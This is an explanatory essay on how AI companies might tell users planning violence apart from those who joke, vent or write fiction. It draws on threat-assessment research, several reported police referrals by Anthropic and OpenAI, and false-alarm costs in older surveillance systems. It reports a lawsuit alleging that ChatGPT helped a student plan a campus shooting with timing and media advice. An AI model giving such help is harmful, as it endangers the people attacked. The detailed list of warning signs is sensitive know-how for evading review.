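Language models weaken Jonas and Harper's first objection. A database of purchases rarely shows why someone bought something, so the software had to learn what a plan looked like from past attacks. A language model can recognise a plan that someone writes down, even if no earlier attacker planned anything similar. A clear statement of intent could have a far higher likelihood ratio than any pattern of purchases. But the base rate stays the same, and many people who write about violence never state a plan.

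Recent tests show that the benefit depends heavily on the model. *AICompanionBench* (2026) had 20 language models judge chats between people and AI companions. The share of safe chats wrongly labelled harmful ranged from 3% for the best model to 90% (417 of 465) for the worst. The models had the most trouble when the intent was only implied.

In the invented example, a language model could read the accounts of the million harmless people and 90 planners the detector flagged. If it kept 90% of the planners and 3% of the harmless people, its ratio would be 30. About 30,000 harmless people and 81 planners would remain, and human review would need a ratio of about 41 instead of 1,200. If the model kept 90% of both groups, its ratio would be 1 and it wouldn't help.

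The ratio of 30 assumes that the model doesn't repeat the detector's mistakes, but Akpinar and colleagues' results suggest that it often would. They used a simple classifier to choose which replies a language model should judge, and counted a reply as a problem only if both flagged it. Average precision, the share of flags that were right, was 80% for the language model alone and 86% for the two together. By a rough calculation from those averages, adding the classifier removed about a third of the false positives. It would have removed nearly three-quarters if the two had made their mistakes independently, because it passed on only 27% of the replies. The classifier was still useful because the language model didn't have to run on most of the replies.

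Two models with the same accuracy score can flag very different numbers of innocent people. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a test with invented employees, two language models looked for insiders who threatened their company. Both scored 0.80 on F1, a common measure that combines missed cases and false positives in the final verdicts, but one had escalated three people for closer review and the other 41. Stronger models than many of those tested now exist and may have lower false-positive rates, but a company has to measure those rates on its own users.

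More context does not always improve a model's judgement. *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs* (2025) warns that language models can be poor at interpreting events outside the text and socially nuanced talk about conflict, and that researchers often overlook this. *Words Like Knives* (2025) gave models the backstory of a relationship and asked them to judge what the people said to each other. The backstory generally helped, but when it made a speaker look bad, two of the models rated that person's words as more harmful than human readers did.

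The same thing could happen with a flagged account. A model that has just read an angry message from March may see a threat in an ordinary question from April, and the company would then count the March message twice. To check for this, the company could have a second model or reviewer judge the April question alone before reading it together with the March message.

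## Deciding which evidence makes a case stronger

Reviewers need to know which details should count, whether they judge a message alone or together with the rest of an account. Police officers, psychologists and schools use threat assessment, which means judging whether a person who causes concern is moving towards violence. Signs that the person is getting closer to acting matter more than how frightening their words are. A man who calmly works out which evening his manager will be alone may be much closer to an attack than one who writes a page of gory insults about his manager and then goes to bed.

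### The signs assessors look for

Seven of the main signs are below, with invented chats as examples. Leakage means telling other people about an attack beforehand. A last-resort outlook is the belief that violence is the only option left.

| Sign | What a user might write | Why a harmless user might write it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated intent | "I'm going to make them pay for this" | He is angry and will have calmed down by morning |
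| Named target | The full name of one supervisor, week after week | She is preparing a formal complaint |
| Date | "None of this will matter after the 14th" | That is the day of his exam or court hearing |
| Access to means | "Picked up my rifle today" | He hunts |
| Preparation | A sacked worker asks when his old boss finishes work | He wants to return his keys without meeting him |
| Leakage | "I told my cousin to stay home that day" | He is worried about a storm |
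| Last-resort outlook | "I've tried everything and there's only one way left" | She is thinking of suicide and threatens nobody else |

Every sign has a harmless explanation, so assessors ask whether several signs fit together. A rifle purchase is weak evidence because most people who buy rifles never shoot anyone. It becomes stronger evidence if the buyer has also written about one supervisor for a month and mentioned the 14th, which is that supervisor's last day at work. A planned attack could explain the rifle, the name and the date, while a hunting trip would explain only the rifle.

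### What the FBI found in the files of 63 attackers

Silver, Simons and Craun (2018), in *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters*, looked for such signs in the lives of people who had opened fire on others in populated places. From 160 shootings in the United States between 2000 and 2013, they kept the 63 for which the FBI had police files with enough background, such as interviews with relatives and school or employment records. Two researchers separately answered the same questions about each attacker, covering 104 variables. A third also read the file, and the three then settled their disagreements.

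The attackers had no common profile. They ranged in age from 12 to 88. Nearly all were male, but that does little to narrow the field because about half of the population is male. Only 35% of the adults had a criminal conviction, and the FBI could confirm a diagnosis of mental illness for only a quarter of the attackers. Silver and colleagues advise assessors not to rely on whether someone has a criminal record.

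In the 34 cases where the researchers could tell how long the planning had lasted, 77% of attackers had planned for at least a week. That would give a company some time to notice if the planner wrote to its chatbot. However, the study left out attacks that seemed spontaneous, so we can't tell from it what share of all shooters plan ahead.

The findings on preparation suggest that few attackers would reveal themselves by asking about buildings. Only 14% of the 63 attackers had approached or watched their target beforehand, and 10% had researched the site. Silver and colleagues think this is because attackers often chose people and places they already knew. A man who plans to shoot his colleagues already knows the building, so he doesn't need to ask a chatbot about it. A reviewer therefore shouldn't take it as reassuring that an angry employee has never asked about his office.

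In 64% of cases the attacker had singled out at least one victim. When the researchers could identify the main grievance, it concerned something that had happened in a relationship or at work 49% of the time. A user who keeps returning to one former boss fits that pattern better than a user who hates humanity in general. But more than a third of the attacks had no known individual target, so a user who names no one could still be planning an attack. Most attackers had obtained their guns legally, so the purchase would have looked like any other.

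On average, the people around each attacker had seen four or five behaviours that worried them. ASIS International's *Portrait of a Shooter*, a summary of the study, lists the most common: signs of poor mental health (62%), trouble dealing with other people (57%) and leakage (56%). Partners were the most likely to notice when the attacker was an adult, and classmates and teachers when the attacker was a child. In 83% of cases at least one person who noticed spoke to the attacker about it, in 54% at least one did nothing, and in 41% at least one told the police. These figures overlap because several people often noticed. Mother Jones reports that local police also already knew of other worrying behaviour by the Tumbler Ridge attacker. An AI company normally has none of the information that these people and the police had.

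### How common the signs are among everyone else

The FBI studied only attackers, so its figures don't show how common each sign is among other people, which is the other half of a likelihood ratio. Leakage is strong evidence if one in a thousand other people says similar things, but nearly worthless if one in three does.

The figures on stress also lack a comparison group. The attackers had an average of 3.6 sources of stress in the year before they attacked, but a researcher who asked a hundred ordinary people about their money, health, job and family might get a similar number. The witnesses also knew about the attack when investigators interviewed them, and relatives looking for an explanation will remember an odd remark they would otherwise have forgotten.

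The US Secret Service's research on schools has much the same limitation, but it usefully separates telling a friend about an attack from threatening the victim. Its study of 37 school attacks, which Vossekuil, Fein and colleagues published in final form in 2004, found that in 81% of the attacks at least one other person knew what the attacker was thinking of or planning, but only 17% of the attackers had directly threatened the people they meant to harm. A system that looks only for threats would therefore miss many attackers.

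In 2021 the Secret Service published a study of 67 plots to attack schools that ended before anyone was hurt. Averted plots are useful because they show what people noticed in time to act. But these plots usually came to light because a student had talked or written about them, so the study was bound to find plenty of leakage. It would not include a student who told nobody and gave up the idea.

TRAP-18 is a checklist that the psychologist Reid Meloy developed for assessing people who may commit terrorism alone. It covers eight warning behaviours, including leakage and a last-resort outlook, and ten longer-standing characteristics, such as a personal grievance. In 2019 Meloy and colleagues compared terrorist attackers with other people who had worried the security authorities, and found that only some of the 18 items separated the two groups. This is the right sort of comparison for a chat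 reviewer, who also has to tell worrying people apart from one another, not from the general public. But the groups were small, and a checklist that works for ideological attackers may not work for a man who wants to kill his former wife.

None of these figures applies directly to chatbots, because it isn't clear that telling a chatbot counts as leakage. Silver and colleagues distinguished between behaviour that other people could observe and private material, such as journals and computer files, that nobody was likely to see until after the attack. A chat resembles a private journal, except that a company can read it. Researchers have read the journals of many attackers, but nobody collects the journals of people who write violent fantasies and never attack anyone. Chat companies have similar records, which they could use to measure how often ordinary users write about violent fantasies.

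At least one accused attacker seems to have told ChatGPT a great deal. A woman wounded in the shooting at Florida State University alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT helped a student plan it for nearly a year, with advice on timing and media coverage, according to Mealey's *Injured Woman Claims ChatGPT Helped Plan Florida State Shooting* (2026). In one press report listed in the AI Incident Database, the attacker asks how many people he has to kill to get on the news. A journalism student might ask how many deaths it takes before a shooting makes the national news. The attacker's question is much more alarming because he asked about killing people himself, although someone making a sick joke could have typed the same words.

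### Two users whom Anthropic reported to the police

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported a user in San Francisco and another in Florida. Both cases are hard to judge, partly because each user later gave an explanation that could be true.

The San Francisco user wrote on a Friday afternoon in August that he had bought an AR-15 rifle, and he named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned him and told the police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), which relies on a police report that the San Francisco Standard obtained. The man told the Standard that he had been joking. By 4 September he had not been arrested or charged.

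In his messages, he named a target, claimed to have the means, and implied an intent to kill. The published accounts mention no date and no preparation beyond the rifle. The delay of nearly four days is hard to reconcile with a belief that he was about to act, though it may only mean that nobody finished the review over the weekend. An Anthropic employee told police that he was not worried for his own safety and wanted the incident on record, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026).

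A man with a plan would also say "I was joking" once the police had his name, so the best evidence of whether he was joking is the conversation itself. If he had spent the previous hour trying to provoke Claude with outrageous claims, the joke would be believable. But The American Prospect reports that Anthropic refused to show officers the messages, citing its internal policy. Anthropic told them that the man "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic", and Common Dreams reasonably objects that transcripts would have let the police judge the threat for themselves. Police could look into the rifle, but a rifle in his house would fit both a plan and a joke by a gun owner.

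His earlier behaviour could also matter. Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal in July that it tracks worrying behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process". The Journal found that the company's security staff were already tracking several people involved in incidents it had reported. If the August user was one of them, his record might be stronger evidence than anything he wrote that Friday.

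The Florida user was a 30-year-old woman. At 5:10 a.m. on Saturday 26 September, she told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. About 20 hours later, she wrote that she had got a new gun. Brinsa takes these times from accounts of the arrest report by Gizmodo and another news site. Software flagged the messages, a human team read them, and Anthropic told the police. Deputies arrested her at home without incident. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to the sheriff, she later said she uses AI like a "diary".

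Prosecutors charged the woman on 30 September under a Florida law on written or electronic threats of a mass shooting or terrorism. The charge is a second-degree felony (Wilkins, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, 2026) and carries up to 15 years in prison (International Business Times UK, *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years*, 2026). The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment, the hearing where a defendant answers the charge, for 2 November. Brinsa's account of 1 December mentions no plea or verdict.

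Her case is a little stronger than the San Francisco one in one respect, because she returned to the subject a day later and mentioned a gun. Still, both messages may belong to one bad weekend. Her diary explanation makes it less likely that she wanted to frighten the sheriff's office, since people don't usually expect the subject of a diary entry to read it. But it doesn't show that she had no plan, because attackers keep diaries too, and the FBI's researchers used such writings to work out when attackers began planning. If her account contained months of furious late-night entries about people she never went near, that would support her explanation. It would be harder to believe if she had never written anything like this before and had a recent dispute with the sheriff's office. A conviction wouldn't show whether she was planning an attack, because she is charged with making a threat,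 not with preparing an attack.

### When a threat is specific and still weak

Anthropic reported threats against its staff and offices to the San Francisco police at least nine times in 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's summary of records that the Standard reviewed. Five of the threats came from conversations with Claude or customer support. Several show that a threat can contain all the details expected of a real plan and still be weak evidence.

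On 29 July a user told Claude that they would bomb Anthropic's headquarters that afternoon. The message included a target, a time and a weapon, but it also demanded that Claude call the emergency services, which most people planning a surprise attack would want to avoid. Anthropic went to the police the next day. Its analyst told them that he did not find the threat credible because no attack had occurred. That was a reasonable judgment by then, but nobody could have used the same evidence to assess the threat on the afternoon of the 29th.

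In June, a man in Oklahoma who couldn't get a refund wrote in a support chat that he would come to the office with his pistol. The refund dispute fully explained his temper, and Anthropic has no office in Oklahoma. But an employee ran a background check, found a history of violent crime and judged the threat credible. The check shows that a company can sometimes get evidence from outside the chat. The FBI's findings suggest treating such evidence with care, because most of the adult attackers the FBI studied had no convictions. The man later said that Anthropic "did what it was supposed to do".

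In a similar case, Anthropic gave the FBI messages and data from a user in South Korea who had threatened its headquarters, and the police who visited him found no dangerous materials, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026). This made it less likely that he had the means to attack, but it didn't show whether he intended to.

In all these cases the company was judging threats against itself. Its staff knew useful things an outsider wouldn't, such as that the offices were closed the week of the bomb threat. They may also have taken threats against their colleagues more seriously than the same words about a stranger.

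A case that began with ChatGPT looks much stronger. According to the OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), a Florida man described plans to murder his former girlfriend, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. A deputy who read his messages said they showed a pattern of rehearsal and planning rather than "vague emotional outbursts", in a Palm Beach Post report that The Daily Wire quotes. The deputy saw only the man's side of the conversation, the same gap that the Brazilian farmer's lawyer complained about. Outside the chats, the man allegedly kept contacting the woman from new numbers although she had blocked him, and once sent her the name of her gym while she was inside it. Prosecutors charged him with aggravated stalking and written threats to kill. If the allegations are right, he was already doing some of what he wrote about, which neither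 the joke explanation nor the diary explanation would account for.

### Separating fiction, research, anger and planning

Suppose a user writes, "He leaves the office at six on Tuesdays, always alone." The sentence could come from a thriller, an essay about an old murder, an employee furious with his boss, or a plan. A reviewer can look at what the user wrote before and after it.

| Explanation | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that counts against it |
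|---|---|---|
| Fiction | The user moves the scene to Thursday because the plot needs it | The man, the office and the timetable are real |
| Research | The user compares many past cases and asks about causes, victims and the law | The user loses interest in all the cases but one and begins to compare himself with the killer |
| Anger | The messages follow a quarrel and fade, and the user also talks of resigning or complaining | The messages continue for weeks and the other options disappear |
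| Planning | The questions become narrower and start to involve the user's own day off, money or farewells | The user drops the subject when nothing has stopped him |

The most useful difference between fiction and planning is that a planner needs his facts to be true, while a novelist can change the victim's job or add a second exit to a building. Some novelists will ask how long a real train journey takes, but very few need to know when a living private person walks home. This difference is less useful when a planner says he is writing a novel and changes the names, because that can hide who the target is. He still needs correct answers, though, so he may object to an invented detail that a novelist would accept.

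Anger is harder to separate from planning because many attackers were angry first. It helps to look for a last-resort outlook, the belief that violence is the only option left. A user who asks on Monday how to sue his employer, and on Wednesday how to word his résumé, still sees alternatives. If he writes two weeks later that the lawyer has turned him down, that nobody will hire him and that he is finished with asking nicely, the evidence of planned harm is stronger, even if his language is milder. A reviewer who scored each message only for violent words would wrongly conclude that the risk had fallen.

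Reviewers can check some of what users write against public records. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a report on scams and influence campaigns, OpenAI warns that much of its evidence about the scammers' earnings came from the scammers' own messages and that it could not verify them. But when one user described a campaign to silence Chinese dissidents, investigators searched the internet and found activity that matched some of his account. If a violent chat names a supervisor and mentions a court hearing on the 14th, a reviewer could check whether the supervisor exists and whether the hearing is really on that date. If both are real, the user probably isn't writing pure fiction, but he may just be angry and not planning to hurt anyone.

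### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

Some technical questions are weak evidence of planned harm because professionals ask them every day. A security tester looks for the same weaknesses in a network as a thief does, but the tester has the network owner's permission and can usually prove it with a contract.

Investigators can sometimes also find a cyberattack's victims while the attack is still going on. In July 2025 Anthropic stopped an extortion group that had used Claude against at least 17 organisations, including health and emergency services, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Anthropic Disrupts AI-Powered Extortion Campaign Leveraging Its Claude Chatbot*. The group stole records and demanded ransoms that sometimes reached half a million dollars. If a chat contains files stolen from a real hospital, the reviewer no longer has to guess what the user intends.

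A false identity is sometimes stronger evidence than the question a user asks. OpenAI banned a few accounts that had asked, among other things, for the locations of US federal buildings, which a tourist might also want to know. The users drafted emails as staff of a Hong Kong consulting company, but they wrote to ChatGPT in the simplified characters used in mainland China, mostly during mainland office hours. The mismatch suggested that they were not who they claimed to be, but it did not show why they wanted the information.

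Biological weapons are even harder to judge, because doctors, students and vaccine researchers have to ask about dangerous diseases, and so few people have ever attempted a biological attack that there is no large group of attackers to study. Access to a laboratory could give someone the means to attack, but almost everyone who has it needs it for work. A stated wish to hurt people should therefore count for far more than a technical question or a laboratory job. A claimed profession that doesn't fit the rest of the account should also count for far more. For example, a supposed virologist might ask what a virus is, although he may only be a student trying to sound important.

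### Four case files, from strongest to weakest

These invented files are ranked by how strongly the evidence points to a plan to harm someone. Ranking them by how violent the messages are would give a different order.

A warehouse worker lost his job five weeks ago. In nine conversations since then, he has written about the supervisor who dismissed him, always using the supervisor's full name. On Monday he writes that he has picked up a shotgun and that "it ends on Thursday". That night he asks for help with a note telling his sister who should have his dog.

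His file is the strongest because it combines a target, a date, a weapon and arrangements for afterwards, and because these details built up over several weeks. The note about the dog is especially worrying because it would serve no purpose in a story or an argument. But he may intend to kill only himself on Thursday. The shotgun and the note fit suicide just as well, and the supervisor's name is the main reason to fear for someone else. His sister may know whether he intends to harm anyone besides himself.

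A court has ordered a man to stay away from his former wife, who has moved. He never threatens her. Over three months he asks how to appeal the order, then how to find someone's new address, and finally what time the children's swimming lessons end at a pool near her flat.

This file contains no stated intent, no weapon and almost no angry language. It ranks above the next one because the man's questions have narrowed from a legal problem to a place and a time, and he has kept going after a court told him to stop. Police can confirm the court order in minutes. He may only want to see his children, but that could still frighten his former wife and break the order. If he had asked which places he must avoid, mentioning the same pool would count in his favour.

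An angry customer has failed twice to cancel a subscription. She writes that she will come to the company's head office tomorrow with a gun and shoot whoever is at the front desk. Ten minutes later she asks whether the refund will go to her old bank card. Her account contains nothing like this threat in the previous two years.

The message has an intent, a place, a date and a weapon, so on a simple checklist it would score higher than the former husband's entire account. But all four details come from one sentence written in a moment of fury, so a reviewer shouldn't count them as four separate clues. Her question about the refund suggests she expects to be an ordinary customer next week. The case would become much stronger if she looked up trains to the city that evening.

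A crime writer has sent 600 messages about murder in a year. Many are more graphic than anything in the other files, and ranking accounts by number of violent messages would put this one first. But the town and its inhabitants are invented, and the user has complained that the middle chapters are slow and has twice changed which character is the murderer.

Nearly everything in the account is consistent with someone writing a novel, and another 600 messages of the same kind wouldn't make it more suspicious, but one new fact could. If the next victim had the name and street of the writer's real neighbour, a reviewer would have to reread the recent chapters, although many novelists have based a murder victim on a neighbour. If the writer then asked when the real neighbour was usually at home, the novel would no longer explain the question.

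## Counting the cost of false alarms

If a company wrongly reported the crime writer to the police, the writer would suffer most of the harm. Officers would also lose time they could have spent on the warehouse worker, and other novelists who heard about it might stop using the chatbot. AI companies have published very little about such mistakes. OpenAI gave no outcomes for its 200 referrals, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the company also didn't say how many accounts it had banned. The mistakes of older warning systems are better documented.

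### Five older systems

US banks must report customers who may be laundering money or evading tax. Thousands of American school districts use software such as Gaggle to scan what pupils write on school accounts. In Britain, teachers, police officers and others refer people to Prevent, a government programme that tries to stop them from becoming terrorists. American technology companies must report child sexual abuse images they learn of on their services to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which makes the reports available to police. BioWatch collects air in more than 30 US cities and tests it for germs that terrorists might release.

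The bank total below comes from Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), and the school figures come from Lurye's *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (2025). The number of Prevent referrals comes from Rennolds (2026), and the number that panels took on comes from STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high*. The last two rows draw on NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* and the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015).

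| System | Reports or alerts | What came of them |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by banks, savings associations and credit unions | About 2.2 million in 2025 | The Justice Department could not count the resulting arrests and convictions |
| School software in Lawrence, Kansas | More than 1,200 in ten months | School officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues |
| Prevent | 10,293 in the year to September 2025 | Panels took on 1,810 cases (18%) |
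| Child exploitation reports | 21.3 million in 2025 | NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 as urgent, about one in 400 |
| BioWatch | 149 mistaken detections from 2003 to 2014 | None came from an attack |

Only the school figure is close to a false-positive rate. More than 200 of the Lawrence alerts came from homework. Gaggle also flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The school called members of a photography class to the principal's office over false alerts for nudity.

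Prevent's figures are harder to interpret because the programme assesses whether someone is susceptible to radicalisation, not whether they are planning an attack. In the year to March 2025, 80% of referrals left the process before a panel discussed them, according to the Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025). But officials directed 62% of those to other services, such as schools and doctors. A boy who gets help with his mental health this way was a false alarm about terrorism, but the referral may still have helped him. The share of referrals that panels took on rose from 7% to 17% that year, mainly because the Home Office began counting cases when the panel decided to take them on, not when the person agreed to take part.

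A child exploitation report that isn't urgent can still be correct, since the image itself may be illegal. Many reports are also repeats, as only 48% of the images that companies submitted in 2025 were unique.

Officials disagreed about what counts as a false positive in BioWatch. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs it, said the alerts were not false because the sensors had detected real DNA. Harmless relatives of the bacterium that causes rabbit fever set off most of them. The National Academies' *Introduction and Overview* (2018) says that by 2018 every alert had come from organisms naturally present in the area. A National Academies committee argued that such an alert is a false positive for anyone who has to respond, because there was no attack. Similarly, software that finds a real sentence about killing in a chat has worked as designed, but if the user was joking, the police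 will still visit the wrong person.

### What a wrong alert does to the person

In August 2023, classmates chatting with a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote that "we kill all the Mexico's". Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. Her mother told Lurye that officers interrogated and strip-searched the girl and that she spent the night in a cell. According to her parents' lawsuit, they could not speak to her until the next day. A court put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required a psychological evaluation.

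Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had misused the product, which is meant to catch problems before they become police matters. He wished the school had treated the incident as "a teachable moment". But Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, so staff had little chance to ask the girl's friends what she had meant.

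A case involving Snapchat is closer to what an AI company does. A teenage girl joked about school shootings in a private post. Snapchat's software detected it, and the company told the FBI. Police arrested her at school within hours.

Even a correct alert can hurt the person it is supposed to help. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations. Some of those may have prevented a suicide, but Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, said many children remember the involuntary examination as traumatic and that it doesn't help with their mental health care.

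Simply reading the messages can also cause harm. Newsday reports that alerts in Vancouver, Washington, potentially revealed to school staff that at least six students were gay, transgender or questioning their gender. In Durham, North Carolina, an alert about self-harm led to a student being outed to their family. According to the New West Record, the Vancouver district also accidentally gave reporters links to screenshots of flagged writing, some of it about suicide attempts, and anyone with a link could open them. An AI company that keeps a file of its most alarming chats holds much the same material.

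A company's penalty can outlast a police investigation. In 2022 Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times on a San Francisco father who had photographed his toddler's groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, and the company closed his account and reported him. Police concluded he had committed no crime, but Google did not restore his account. He lost years of emails and family photos. He also lost his phone number, which is partly why the detective on the case had trouble reaching him.

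A referral to Prevent doesn't lead to a criminal record, according to the Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026), and any support is voluntary. But the police and the Home Office track cases in a shared system, which can include a person's ethnicity and mental health. Children aged 11 to 15 made up 36% of referrals in the year to March 2025. In the year to September, 18% of the people referred had a recorded diagnosis of autism. If teachers sometimes mistake an autistic pupil's intense interest in weapons for a threat, autistic pupils will face a disproportionate share of the false alarms, but the figures don't show how often teachers make this mistake.

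Most of the worst examples became known because someone told a journalist or went to court. They show how bad a false alarm can be, but they can't be used to estimate the harm a typical one does.

### Poor leads and tired reviewers

Police can waste time on a report even when the suspicion behind it is correct. More than 10% of the reports that technology companies sent NCMEC in 2025 lacked enough information to show where the offence happened. Amazon's AI division sent more than a million reports, about one in twenty of that year's total, after finding suspected abuse images in data for training AI. According to The Washington Times (2026), none gave a location or a suspect, and NCMEC told the US Senate that police could act on "zero" of them. San Francisco officers had a similar problem when Anthropic refused to show them the messages behind its report, although they did have a name.

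Sources told BuzzFeed News that nobody ever reads most bank reports. Yet criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, checked 94% of their cases against the bank data in fiscal 2025, running more than 3.9 million searches, according to Bramwell in *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations*. Both can be true, because an agent who already has a suspect can look up the name and find a report that has been in the database for two years. The 94% may include cases where the search found nothing useful.

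A warning about violence has little or no value if nobody reads it before the attack. AI companies therefore can't defend a large number of weak referrals by saying that the police may find them useful later, as a bank reasonably could.

It is hard to find out how useful the bank reports are. The law requires the Justice Department to provide statistics on how often they lead to law enforcement action, including arrests and convictions. Money Laundering News reports that the department gave general descriptions instead, because its database could not produce the numbers. The department's first annual statistical report left out two agencies that track some uses of the reports, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

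False alarms can also make reviewers more likely to miss real warnings. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Reading chats is a different task, and trained reviewers may do better than volunteers. But people planning harm are likely to be much rarer than one in a hundred among flagged users, and the Pulitzer Center's account of OpenAI's overloaded team doesn't suggest that its reviewers have much time for each chat.

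Every BioWatch alert was wrong, and health officials decided to disregard each one, sometimes after hours of tense discussion. Being right each time presumably made the next alert easier to disregard. Timothy Persons, the GAO's chief scientist, said in an interview quoted by WGCU (2015) that officials need to know the system is "not crying wolf". Acting on the alerts would have been harmful too. HSToday notes that a false positive can close an airport or lead healthy people to take medicine they don't need.

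Officials can also dismiss a real warning. Between 2019 and 2021, Prevent received three referrals about a teenager who went on to kill three girls in Southport, England, in July 2024. A review found that officials had closed his case too early, according to The New Arab's *Referrals to UK's controversial Prevent scheme surge, with most involving children*. Counter Terror Business' *Prevent referrals at record levels* reports that there was enough evidence to escalate the case, so officials might still have closed it even without the thousands of weak referrals Prevent also received.

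### Why banks report too much

Banks file so many of these reports even though some describe them as one of their most significant compliance costs, according to the GAO. A bank can face a heavy fine for failing to report a money launderer, but it normally pays only for the staff time when it reports an honest customer. BuzzFeed News adds that once a bank has filed, it can go on handling the suspicious money, and profiting from it, with little risk of prosecution.

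Suppose filing a report costs a bank $100 and missing a launderer costs it a $1 million fine (both figures are invented). Filing then saves the bank money on average whenever the chance that the customer is a launderer is higher than one in 10,000. It makes sense for the bank to send these reports even if it knows that nearly all of them are about honest people, since it doesn't pay for the customer's trouble or the investigator's wasted time.

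In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts models investigators who can't check every transaction and rely on banks to point out the suspicious ones. As fines for missed launderers rise, banks report transactions that are less and less suspicious. Eventually the reports no longer help investigators decide where to look, as would happen if banks reported every customer.

A former IRS agent's experience fits the model. Writing for the law firm Adams and Reese, the agent recalls that bankers often put real effort into their reports but based many of them largely on the amount of cash involved. This is odd because banks already file a separate report on large cash transactions, whether or not they suspect anything. They filed roughly 167 million of those in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, according to the GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024).

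The same pressure exists outside banking. Tennessee's law punishes hesitation but doesn't address cases like the 13-year-old's. After Congress required technology companies to report suspected child sex trafficking, reports of it rose by 323% in 2025. NCMEC sees this as a more realistic picture of a crime that companies had under-reported, and it may well be right. But Takáts's model also predicts a rise in reports after a new legal duty, and the total doesn't show how much of the increase comes from legal caution.

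A widely publicised miss can have a similar effect without any new law. Prevent referrals were 34% higher between the Southport attack and the following March than in the same period a year earlier. The Home Office warned against attributing the trend directly to the attack, though it said greater public awareness may have contributed. AI companies have been under this kind of pressure since Tumbler Ridge. The public learned about that account because people died, but someone a company wrongly reports for planning a murder has good reasons not to tell anyone.

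Takáts suggested lower fines and a fee for each report. A fee seems a bad idea for threats to life, because it could discourage a company from reporting a real one. NCMEC uses a milder method. It tells companies when their reports consistently lack substance, and it publishes a list of those whose reports mostly fail to show where the offence took place. Three companies on the list, Amazon AI Services, Grindr and X.AI, had improved significantly by early 2026. The list may not be the only reason, because a US senator had also written angry letters to technology companies.

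### People who stop confiding in a chatbot

Someone who fears a visit from the police may stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, including thoughts they would never act on. Researchers call this a chilling effect. It is the hardest of these harms to measure because there is no record of the conversations people avoid.

The best-known evidence that surveillance deters people from lawful reading comes from Wikipedia. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined traffic to 48 articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the US government was collecting. Views fell by roughly a fifth. Reading about car bombs on Wikipedia is legal, so many of the people who stayed away were probably just curious or nervous. But interest in terrorism could have dropped for other reasons. Looking something up is also very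 different from confiding in a chatbot, so the effect on chatbot users may not be the same.

The evidence on chatbots is thinner. The Florida woman whom Anthropic reported said she used AI like a diary, and other people who do the same may have read about her arrest. They may also have read about leaked documents on OpenAI. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) says these documents show that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive and personal, to improve the company's models. If users became more guarded in the autumn of 2026, it would be hard to tell whether they feared the police or disliked the idea of a contractor reading their private conversations.

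The harm from wrongly cutting off a user also depends on what the chatbot would have done. It might have calmed an angry man down or persuaded him to call his sister. It might also have made things worse, as the lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting alleges. Under OpenAI's planned rule for ending chats, cutting off a user who seems fixated on violence could interrupt a dangerous train of thought or take away the only place where he was talking about it. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI is still working out how to recognise warning signs reliably, so some of the people it cuts off will be harmless.

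People planning harm can read news reports about referrals. If they respond by hiding their plans from the assistant, the company loses some of its best evidence, while careless jokes still trigger flags. A larger share of the remaining flags would then be false alarms, though a few planners might also lose the assistant's help.

### What the systems caught, and what a check costs

Four of the five systems have identified real cases. School officials in Lawrence say that Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. In 2025, NCMEC received more than 800 reports in which an offender had travelled to meet a child. The head of the IRS's criminal investigators says the bank data is "often the first signal that something isn't right".

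Prevent has supported more than 6,000 people since 2015, according to the Home Office. Of the 1,123 cases from the year to March 2025 that had closed, 85% ended with no further concern about radicalisation. This is weaker evidence of Prevent's success than it seems, because it includes people whom a panel took on only to find out whether there was any risk, and some of them would never have become terrorists even without a mentor.

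BioWatch, the exception, cost nearly $87 million in 2015 and had never detected an attack. There may have been none to detect, so that alone doesn't prove it useless. But the GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) concluded that the Department of Homeland Security lacked reliable information about whether the system could detect one, so nobody had shown that it provided any protection to justify its false alarms.

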